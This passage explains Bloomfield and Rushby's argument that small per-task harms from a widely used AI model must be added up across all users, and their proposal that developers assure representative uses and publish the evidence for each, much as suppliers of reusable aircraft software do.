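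Grading by use can also underrate small harms from a widely used model. If a model wastes an hour of someone's time in one of every 10,000 tasks, each customer could reasonably class the failure as minor. At a billion tasks a day, it would waste 100,000 hours daily, more than most people work in a lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable at this scale. An authority would therefore have to add up the harm across all customers, which no single customer can do.

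Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers and governments work through all eight steps for a set of representative uses, including everyday ones as well as the worst cases. A developer could then publish the evidence for each use and the conditions it depends on, as suppliers of reusable aircraft software do. A hospital that wanted to summarise patients' records could start from the closest example and check only the differences. This would save the most time for common uses, and a customer with an entirely new use would still have to begin with the hazards.
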